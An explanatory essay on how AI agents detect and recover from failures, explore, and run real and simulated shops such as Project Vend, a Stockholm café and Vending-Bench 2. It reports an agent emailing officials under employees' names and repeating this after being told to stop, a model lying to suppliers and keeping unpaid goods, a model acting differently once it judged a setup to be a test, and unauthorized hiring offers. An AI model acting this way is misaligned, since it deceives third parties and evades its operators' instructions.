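A robot that drops a plate can still load the dishwasher if it notices the drop, works out why it happened and grips the next plate differently. To make this kind of repair, an agent predicts the result of each step before taking it. Afterwards it observes the actual result, compares it with the prediction and looks for the cause of any difference. It then decides whether to retry the step, revise the plan or stop.

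An agent can fail at any point in this cycle. Suppose a robot dog patrols between four markers, and a hidden fault turns it 2 degrees too far left on every leg. If the model never predicts where the next marker should appear, it has nothing to compare with the camera image. Even with a prediction, it may treat a small difference as noise until the difference has grown. It may also attribute the error to its last turn and correct only that one, so the error returns on the next leg. Repeating the leg doesn't help, because the fault is still there. The model has to aim 2 degrees further right every time, or stop and call someone to inspect the robot.

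Berman and colleagues' navigation tests included a patrol like this and the task with invisible walls, where the model has to notice that something is blocking the robot and then find a new route. Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at noticing incomplete turns but worse at the invisible-wall task. The researchers interpret this as better self-correction but weaker replanning around obstacles the model can't see, so a model can improve at one part of the cycle while getting worse at another.

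### Judging whether a step worked

Comparing a result with a prediction is hard when the only evidence is a camera picture. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell from recordings of 2,197 robot attempts whether each had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a model recognizes and the share of failures it catches, so guessing scores 0.50. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than almost all the general ones.

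The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, such as judging whether a peg has gone all the way into its hole, none scored above 0.60. The study did not include the newest models, which would probably score higher overall. But a camera may not show whether two parts are touching, so a force sensor might help more than a better model.

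In doubtful cases, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success. This error is worse for repair than a false alarm, which usually leads to one unnecessary retry, because an agent never fixes a failure it has not detected. More reasoning did not remove the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the picture to the part that shows the result raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points.

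### Finding the cause

An agent told only that it failed has little basis for changing its next attempt. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated household tasks by varying what they told a model after a failure. Repeating that the step had failed helped little. Stating the cause helped more, raising three small models' success rates from 20–22% to 24–28%. Even then, the models failed more than 70% of the time, so they must also have had trouble finding or carrying out a remedy.

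Models can learn to diagnose failures by training on examples with known causes. Pan and colleagues made such examples by taking a successful run in a simulator, rewinding it to the start of a step, and adding a single fault, such as closing the gripper too high. They trained a model on the results and passed its diagnoses to GPT-5.5, which was writing the robot's programs. The success rate was on average 13.9 percentage points higher than with diagnoses from the same model before training.

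### Second tries and practice runs

Some newer Claude models pulled ahead only after failed attempts, both at balancing a pole and in a new game resembling pinball, in which the model works the flippers to keep a ball in the air. On first attempts at these two tasks, Opus 4 and 4.1 were very slightly ahead of most later models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 then improved much more over the following attempts. Some of that improvement could be luck, because the best of several attempts usually beats the first even if the model learns nothing. But the older models could get lucky too, and they gained much less.

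The models seem to learn mostly from the last few steps. When researchers cut the history in robot-arm tests to the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some models did better, perhaps because the older material had been confusing. But the opening turns also mattered. Without the first one, models stopped following basic conventions and repeated themselves without making progress.

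Practice runs helped models cross the L-shaped hallway open-loop. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, the Opus models needed several, and even smaller models eventually learned the course. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 could complete the longer course, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning one sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

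### Building with blocks

Sometimes the right response to failure is to try something the agent has no immediate reason to think will work. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, Princeton University, 2025) tests this with more than 50 building tasks, in which a simulated robot arm has to put cubes at given positions so that they stay there. The agent receives the positions as text and can use ready-made commands for actions such as picking up and placing a cube.

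The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the more capable set-up, agents had three attempts at each task and wrote themselves a summary of what they had learned. They solved over 90% of the easy tasks, which mostly require placing cubes in a sensible order. On the 27 hard tasks, the best agent solved two and nearly all the others solved none.

One hard task is to build a T from three cubes, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle of the lower one, directly above its edge, and the slightest push tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 4/√2, or 2.8 cm, from the middle, far enough to support both upper cubes.

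Claude Opus 4.6 tried the obvious placement three times in its first attempt, and the cube fell every time. It guessed that the two upper cubes would hold each other up if it could get both in place. In the end it held one of them in the gripper and concluded that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. In its last summary, it mentioned "angling" as a possible but unlikely solution, which it never tested.

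Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, describe other wrong diagnoses by the same agent. When four tightly packed cubes kept knocking into each other, it blamed one way of gripping for being inaccurate and did not check. When it had to get two cubes into mid-air, it planned around an invisible base, although its first attempt had already shown cubes landing on the floor at that spot. (The solution is to hold both cubes in the gripper at once.)

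Ghugare and colleagues think the main bottleneck is a lack of exploration, meaning that the agents always do what seems most likely to finish the task and never experiment to learn more. The agents had time to experiment in at least one case. On a staircase task, the agent calculated that a new attempt would take about nine placements and about 25 of the 54 seconds available.

But Ghugare and colleagues count both moving cubes and thinking of new plans as "exploration." The T can be solved from the geometry alone, without experimenting. The agent knew where the cubes were and how wide they were, but it didn't think of turning one. The results are also rough, since the researchers ran each test only once, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier.

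### Counting exploration errors

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures exploration from an agent's moves alone. The agent walks around a grid and discovers what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and the agent can do some tasks only after completing others. If no known task is ready, the agent has to explore. If the final task is ready, it should exploit what it knows and go there.

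A move counts as an error if no sensible strategy would produce it, such as one that takes the agent away from every useful destination or around another loop of familiar cells. It is an exploration error if the agent needed to explore at that point, and an exploitation error if the agent needed to use what it already knew. If either exploring or using its knowledge would have been reasonable, the error counts as both.

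Across 13 models, exploration errors accounted for nearly all of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to the task's design, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found.

When the software gave the agent a structured list of what it had seen and done, both kinds of error fell. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 51.9% to 88.9%.

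Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of these grids without such help, but made little progress on the hard building tasks. This is probably because the grid shows the agent which neighbouring cells it can enter, so it only has to choose an unvisited one, while the block-building task doesn't list "turn the bottom cube" as an option.

Other work also finds that models settle too soon. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a limited number of guesses to find the highest point of an unknown landscape. The models often committed early to a nearby peak and spent their remaining guesses around it. Simple search programs did better. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) partly attributes the problem to training that rewards only finished tasks, and proposes a separate phase in which the agent looks around before it receives a goal.

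### Tasks that involve waiting

In a kitchen, a correct step may show no result for several minutes. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this in a simulated kitchen. In one set of tasks, any ingredients that need cooking are already cooked, so the agent can work through the steps in sequence. In the other, the agent has to cook, fry or boil ingredients and should do other work while it waits. An attempt counts as a success only if it takes no more than one and a half times the minimum number of steps.

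The best model, GPT-4o, completed 47% of the sequential tasks and 11% of the overlapping ones when it could see the result of each action. Without that feedback, it completed at most 14% and 1%. On the overlapping tasks, it most often failed by breaking the rule that each station holds one item at a time. It also tended to repeat moves after something went wrong. In a variant with more detailed rules, it sometimes assumed that meat on the stove had already finished cooking.

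GPT-4o is now very old, and better software has also raised scores on these tasks. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, an open model, scored 31% on the overlapping tasks using much the same one-action-at-a-time method. With a graph-based planner, the same model scored 72% to 82%. These agents could take up to three times the minimum number of steps, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original 11%.

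### Learning an unfamiliar game

The strongest evidence that models can now explore comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%.

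GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had tested roughly 500 members of the public and calculated each level's median only from those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation had previously compared models with the second-best player, a harder standard. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

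Some of Astra's methods closely follow the repair cycle. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols, and a third to check those predictions against what it observed.

Memory made a large difference. In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. There it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. A player who forgets a rule from the first level has to discover it again. In the robot-arm tests, by contrast, deleting old history mostly did no harm, because the arm's next movement depends mainly on where the arm and the objects are now.

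Astra's result makes it hard to argue that language models can't explore. We don't know whether Astra could solve the hard block-building tasks, because Ghugare and colleagues tested older models. Astra would be a good model to try on the T.

### What a game leaves out

ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can establish a rule by trying something once. Physical measurements vary from one trial to the next, so an agent has to decide how many times to repeat them.

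Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested that decision in a simulated protein laboratory. The agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. About 15% of measurements fail, and the rest have a typical error of 7.3%. If one candidate is 5% better than another, a single reading of each ranks them in the wrong order about 31% of the time. Four readings of each reduce this to about 17%, but use eight of the 60 measurements.

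On an artificial set of candidates, sensible fixed rules used 24% to 38% of their measurements to retest candidates they had already measured. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of theirs this way, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which was closest to the rules, used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose its winner after measuring it only once. All five models ended with a slightly worse candidate than the simplest rule found, though Sol did at least as well as that rule on two sets of real protein data.

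The three models that repeated too much had trouble generating untried candidates. Giving them a summary of their readings barely changed their behaviour, but giving them a list of untried candidates made them repeat less. This resembles the difference between the grid and the blocks, where the same model did well when its options were visible and badly when it had to generate them. Karim and Keon gave their agents no tools, so an agent that could write its own search program might have done better.

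Exploring in a game also carries little risk. A wrong move uses up one action, and a player who gets stuck can start again. In a workshop, an experiment uses material and machine time, and its result may come late. Similarly, an agent running a store may not learn that it forgot to place an order until the shelf is empty. The longer the delay, the more steps the agent has built on the mistake, and the more possible causes it has to consider.

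Some mistakes also rule out another try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and ruins the part with probability *b*, and the agent keeps trying until one or the other happens, then

chance of eventual success = *s* / (*s* + *b*)

GPT-6 Astra fitted the round puzzle piece into its slot in 10% of attempts. If nothing can break and the attempts are independent, repeated tries will eventually get the piece in. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of breaking the piece, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.10/0.15, or 67%, and at a 10% chance of breakage it is 50%. Wear makes this worse, since a slot that has been knocked twenty times may no longer fit the piece.

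Even when nothing breaks, a failed attempt can leave the robot in a situation its plan did not cover. A gripper that misses a cup can try again, but if it knocks the cup over, it has to stand the cup up first. Robot tests usually start every attempt from a tidy scene, so they rarely measure how well robots recover from these situations. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and Lu, 2026) collects more than 2,000 situations that robot models got themselves into on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where the best models succeed nearly 100% of the time. It sorts them into four levels, according to whether the robot needs to repeat an action, change it, restore an object, or restore its surroundings.

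*Recova* (2026) describes a system for real robots that treats restoring the scene as a separate task. An agent monitors progress, chooses a recovery, and checks that the scene is workable again before resuming the original task. If it has no suitable recovery, a person demonstrates one, and the robot can learn from the demonstration.

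## Buying, stocking and scheduling

An agent can run a shop if people stack the shelves and serve the customers. The agent mostly decides what to buy, how much, when, and at what price to sell it. Anthropic and Andon Labs have given language models this job in several real shops since early 2025. The office vending machines eventually made money, but a store in San Francisco was still losing money in September 2026, as was a café in Stockholm in November. Bad orders caused some of the losses, but others came from rent, wages and a shortage of customers, which even a perfect buyer would have faced.

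### The routine

A stock manager first forecasts how much will sell before the next delivery. They count what is on the shelf, order enough to cover the difference, and check the delivery, since suppliers sometimes send the wrong goods or too few. They price each item high enough to cover its cost and help pay the rent. In a café they also use the forecast to set the staff rota, because baristas are paid even when they have no one to serve.

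Mistakes early in this cycle carry through to later steps. If the forecast is too high, the shop buys too much food and schedules too many people. If the count is wrong, the order will be wrong even if the agent's arithmetic is right. Automation can fail even at counting, which looks like the easiest part to automate. *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Starbucks scrapped an AI counting tool after a full national rollout.

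A count of the shelf isn't enough to decide when to order, because more goods may already be on the way. Shopkeepers therefore use the inventory position:

inventory position = on hand + on order − owed

"On order" means goods the shop has ordered but not yet received, and "owed" means goods promised to customers but not yet handed over. A shop with 20 cans on the shelf, 60 on order and 15 owed has a position of 65.

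Suppose a shop sells ten cans a day and deliveries take three days. It will sell 30 cans while it waits, so its rule is to order 60 whenever the position falls to 40 or less, which leaves ten to spare. An agent that forgets the orders it has already placed applies the same rule to the shelf alone:

| Day | On the shelf at opening | Position, if the agent follows the rule | Correct decision | Forgetful agent |
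|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Order 60 | Orders 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | Wait | Orders 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | Wait | Orders 60 |
| 3 | 70, after the first delivery | 70 | Wait | Waits, with 120 more on the way |

*An invented shop that sells ten cans a day.*

The forgetful agent receives 180 cans instead of the 60 it needed, and has 170 on the shelf by day 5. With cans, this mostly ties up cash and space. The agent won't order again until day 18, and a careful agent would also have bought 180 cans by then, in three orders six days apart.

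With fresh food the result is much worse. If each delivery keeps for seven days, including the day it arrives, the forgetful agent throws away 100 of its 180 units. It discards the last of these at the end of day 11, so the shop opens on day 12 with nothing to sell and waits three days for more. The same fault can therefore cause a large surplus one week and a shortage the next.

The obvious remedy is to have software keep the list of open orders and calculate the position, so that the model doesn't have to remember anything, but this works only if the list is right. Suppose the supplier goes out of business after taking the first order, and nobody deletes it. The shelf is empty by day 4, but the position still includes the 60 cans that will never come. With nothing left to sell, the position stays at 60 and never triggers another order.

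### Project Vend, phase one

The first of the real shops was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it at a loss for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

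The agent kept track of its stock and bought more when supplies ran low, so reordering was not its main problem. It was also good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk.

It was much worse at setting prices. After an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, other people started ordering metal cubes too, and the agent quoted them prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an easy profit when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

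The agent also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. That discount loses money on any item with a margin below 25%. For example, a snack that costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00 brings in $2.25 after the discount. The agent agreed to drop its discount codes when an employee questioned them, but was offering them again within days.

People did all the physical work. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and charged the shop by the hour. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment, so the agent never had to deal with a real supplier that cheated it or went bankrupt. Anthropic does not say how many hours of help the shop used or how often someone had to correct the agent.

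The other shops Andon Labs was running at the time did no better. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from staff. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly for the long term, and they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

### Phase two, with better tools

The business did much better in the second half of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) covers this phase. The shop grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared over time, though the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

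The amounts were small. In one message, the agent's manager (a second AI agent) reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a third-quarter target of $15,000. It gave the remainder as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Several of the new tools matched particular errors from phase one. The stock system always showed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell a cube at a loss by accident. A web browser let the agent check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. The agent could also send a payment link and collect the money before ordering, so a customer who changed their mind no longer left it with an unwanted special order. A reminder tool and a customer database stored information that the agent would otherwise have had to keep in its notes.

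Anthropic says one of the most useful improvements was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request for it. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. It could already search the web for prices in phase one, so the earlier problem was partly that it didn't do so routinely.

The manager helped less. Anthropic had added it to put pressure on the shopkeeping agent, and discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment for customers and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so this may have been a common-mode failure, in which the manager missed the same things as the shopkeeper.

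It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tools. The model changed during the same months, and customers grew tired of pestering it for discounts. Some tungsten cubes became profitable partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could put logos on them in-house. Running the old model with the new tools would have helped separate these causes.

The agents still needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. The shopkeeping agent could not pay suppliers, so a person was involved in every purchase. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that people and agents earned the profits together. Someone who had to pay for all this help might not have made a profit.

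### A store in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to ordinary retail, giving one agent a store in San Francisco, called Andon Market, and another a café in Stockholm. According to the company's September account, summarized in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, but the store and the café were losing money. High rent and the wages of human staff made it hard to turn a profit, although the company saw better work from each new model.

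Outside reports agree about the losses. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a report by the news site SFGATE, describes a store with no customers and nothing useful for sale that was losing money quickly. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses but says the employees were satisfied.

The agent influences demand by choosing the goods, since people have little reason to visit a shop with nothing they need. An empty store may therefore be partly a result of the agent's choices, though a single visit is weak evidence of how many people come on other days.

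### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, while an agent called Mona does nearly everything else, including hiring and buying. Mona first ran on a Google Gemini model. It did well in many ways. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained the permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers.

In the first week, the agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. The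 shelf also held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and some industrial rubbish bags, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

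That explanation fits repeated orders, which involve the same fault as the example with the cans. It doesn't fit the eggs, because an agent that remembered every order could still buy eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. To avoid that, the agent needs to check each purchase against a list of the kitchen's equipment. The canned tomatoes are a different mistake, since they solve the spoilage but hardly anyone wants them in a fresh sandwich.

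The café spent its money quickly at first. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café went on to spend about $15,000 with suppliers and make about $9,000 in sales.

Andon Labs then switched the agent to GPT-5.5, which had the opposite fault and failed to reorder things that had run out. Understocking is harder to spot than a shelf of surplus gloves because missed sales don't appear in the accounts. It can also distort the forecast. If ten people a day want a sandwich but the café has only four, the till records four sales. An agent that treats sales as demand will order four again, and any further shortage will lower its next order too. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5.5.

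By November the café was still not profitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

### Separating the causes of the café's losses

Set-up costs account for much of the early spending. Landymore writes that the agent spent over three quarters of its budget on needless supplies, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution says much of the money went on one-time opening costs. The second account is more plausible, because the agent spent more than $16,000, and all the eggs, tomatoes, napkins and gloves would probably come to a few hundred dollars at ordinary wholesale prices. Those purchases are still good evidence of poor judgement.

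The $15,000 spent with suppliers is stronger evidence against the agent. Cafés typically spend about a third of their sales on ingredients, so sales of $9,000 should need about $3,000 of ingredients. Some of the remaining $12,000 may have gone on equipment or on stock that the café could still sell. But a bad location doesn't explain buying more than the café sells, so much of the rest was probably the agent's fault.

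Demand then fell sharply. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reports 50 to 80 customers a day in early May, many of them curious about the AI. If each customer made one purchase, the drop to fewer than ten purchases a day in November is at least 80%. Sales of $5,700 over the first two weeks average roughly $5 to $8 per customer, so ten purchases would bring in at most about $80.

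That demand can determine whether an order was sensible. At one napkin per customer, 6,000 napkins would last between 75 and 120 days at the May level, which is an ordinary bulk purchase. At ten customers a day, they would last 600 days. A human manager might also have mistaken the opening crowd for normal trade.

Rent and wages decide how many customers the café needs. The number of purchases a day at which it breaks even is

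break-even = daily rent and wages / money left from each purchase after ingredients

Suppose rent and wages come to $300 a day (an invented figure) and a $6 purchase leaves $4 after ingredients. The café would then need 75 purchases a day to break even, which it might have managed in its first weeks. With ten purchases, it would lose $260 a day before paying for the model. Perfect buying would barely help, because even free ingredients would reduce that loss by only $20.

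The agent may still have caused some of the shortfall in demand, since customers who find no sandwiches may not come back. Estimating how much it caused would require a comparison with a similar café on a similar street run by a human manager, which was not available.

### A simulated year

These shops differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of models, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one vending machine, and scores it by its bank balance after a simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, emails them to negotiate, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

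The simulation includes several problems that phase one of Project Vend lacked. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or send something other than what they advertised. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model has to track its orders for much longer than it can remember them unaided. It gets tools for notes and reminders to help.

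| Model | Bank balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,500 |

*Selected average scores on Vending-Bench 2 as of November 2026, to the nearest $100. Each model starts with $500.*

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its score was about 33 times its starting money, but only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs has calculated a good strategy could make.

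Progress has been fast: Andon Labs fits a line through the record scores, and it rises by $822 a month. A line through records can only go up, so it is a poor guide to how the next model will score. Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth, although it is one of the strongest models at other work.

Fable 5.2 seems to have done badly partly because it recalled the paper behind the benchmark and identified the shop as a test. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than it needed to. 新智元 adds that, according to Andon Labs, this caution only partly explains the low score. Fable 5.2 might order differently if it treated the shop as real, so its score is an uncertain guide to how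 it would run a real shop.

The price a model pays matters a lot in this simulation. Andon Labs finds that the top models use their tools steadily all year and are good at getting low prices, by bargaining or by finding another supplier. Some of the bargaining would be risky with real suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol lied to simulated suppliers about competing quotes and kept goods it had not paid for.

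### What the simulation omits

The simulation records goods automatically when they arrive, so its stock count can't be wrong in the way a real storeroom's can. The agent moves them to the machine with a software command, so nobody has to carry them. A vending machine has no kitchen, which rules out the mistake with the eggs, and no baristas to schedule.

It has almost no fixed costs either. A $1 profit on each of two drinks covers the $2 daily fee, which comes to $730 a year. A café has to pay rent and wages however little it sells. The fees for running the model are also small in the simulation. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs. The larger figure is about $2.20 a day, and the café must have been spending far more than that if its model fees matched the revenue from even a few purchases. Its agent presumably has much more to read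 and write, because staff, customers and officials send it messages.

The simulation's largest omission is probably demand. Its customers buy according to a formula, so a model that stocks popular drinks at fair prices can count on selling them, whereas the agent in Stockholm first has to get people to come in.

In the simulation, GPT-5.5 turned $500 into about $7,500, which it could hardly have done without restocking the machine for most of the year. The same model failed to reorder in the café. Different software may partly explain this, because the simulated shop updates its own stock record, while a café's record is accurate only if someone enters every delivery, spoiled loaf and sandwich sold.

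The simulation seems to have been a fair guide to the real vending business. Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline on the original Vending-Bench in May 2025, and by the end of that year the best models could run real vending machines at a profit, technews reports. Office vending machines, with little or no rent and a building full of potential customers, are much closer to the simulation than a café is. But all the scores come from Andon Labs, the company that built the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the results on its *Vending-Bench 2* page from Andon Labs' public leaderboard, so the page isn't an independent check.

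In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent online businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales in total, and ten had sold nothing. All 15 were losing money, but the largest loss was only $503 because they had no rent or baristas to pay for.

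## Dealing with permits, staff, suppliers and customers

A café owner in Sweden has to register the business with the municipality before opening. According to *Starta kafé* (2025), a guide for small cafés from the national food agency, Livsmedelsverket, registration is usually quick, but the owner may also need permits, for example for outdoor seating. The agent running Andon Café had to deal with the authorities responsible for these steps, and then every day with baristas, wholesalers and customers. Most of this work is reading and writing, which language models do well, but they have more trouble proving who they are and deciding whom to believe.

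### Not knowing a rule, and having no standing to follow it

A permit office usually wants the applicant to be a legally recognized person or company, and wants a named person to sign the form. The office then knows whom to hold liable if the form is false or the business breaks the permit's conditions. The applicant also has to wait while the office checks the application.

In Sweden, people commonly log in to services and sign documents with BankID, an electronic ID linked to a personal identity number. An agent has no such number, so it has to ask a person to sign. The company that runs BankID tells users always to read what they are signing. If that person signs without reading, the website still accepts the signature, but it no longer shows that anyone has checked the application.

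Some of this friction is deliberate. Stockholm's city government, Stockholms kommun, has defended the rule that a place needs a kitchen to get a permanent alcohol licence. Because a kitchen is expensive, applicants have to show how they are financing it and submit a business plan, which helps officials spot unserious or criminal applicants in advance. Agents can now write a convincing business plan for almost nothing, so officials will learn less from the plan alone than they used to, though applicants still have to pay for the kitchen.

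An agent can break a rule because it doesn't know the rule, or because it knows the rule but lacks the authority to comply. Both problems arose in one conversation at Project Vend, the office shop at Anthropic. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, the agent asked that employee to become its security officer and started negotiating at $10 an hour. That is well below California's minimum wage, which the agent could have looked up. But Anthropic had not authorized it to employ anyone, so even an offer at a legal wage would have been unauthorized. A prompt can include the minimum wage, but a company has to grant the authority to hire and accept responsibility for the result.

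### The café's permits

Andon Labs signed the café's lease and gave it to the agent. PYMNTS reports that the agent turned the lease into a prioritized list of tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

The agent applied for the outdoor seating permit by itself, through a police website that didn't require BankID. It included its own sketch of the site, although it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and the agent later got the permit.

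The sketch resembles the errors of the robots that steered by a wrong map, because the agent needed to know what was on the pavement and guessed instead. Anyone at the café with a phone and a tape measure could have told it. The application also had to be truthful, and a drawing of a street the agent had never seen looks like a record even though it is at best a guess.

A permit also creates work. Trafikkontoret, Stockholm's traffic office, set conditions in 2021 that require the holder to clear snow and treat ice within 2 metres of the seating, and to put the snow along the kerb, where the ploughs can reach it. An agent can get the permit on its own, but it then needs a barista to clear the snow.

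More seriously, the agent emailed the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. When told to stop, it wrote to them again under another employee's name.

The agent sent emails under colleagues' names to shorten a wait. Someone had told it not to, and it could presumably have asked its questions under its own name, so neither ignorance nor lack of standing explains this well. An official who receives such an email may treat it as a statement by the employee, who didn't write it and may not know it exists. The second email might mean that the agent forgot the instruction, or that it thought the instruction covered only the first colleague. Email software that always adds the agent's real name would prevent both errors, as long as the agent can't edit it.

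### People who never agreed to take part

Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before companies let agents work without oversight, not as a commercial venture. It publicly reported the emails to the licensing department, which are the kind of failure it was looking for.

The programmer Simon Willison objects that the officials and suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. The police had to review a drawing the agent had invented. Suppliers often got several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" when the agent tried to cancel or change a mistaken order. Willison considers it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and thinks human operators should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects others.

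People also submit bad sketches and send suppliers panicky emails, but doing so takes up their own time, which limits how often they do it. An agent can draw another sketch in seconds, while the official takes as long as before to read it. Suppliers can charge for late changes or drop a difficult customer, but the police can't refuse to deal with a café just because its applications are tiresome.

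One café wastes little of anyone's time, so the strength of the objection depends partly on how many agents there will be. Under Willison's remedy, an agent would need approval for every message and would no longer be running the business alone. Requiring approval only for official applications and changes to orders would interrupt the agent much less, and would have covered most of the cases Willison complains about.

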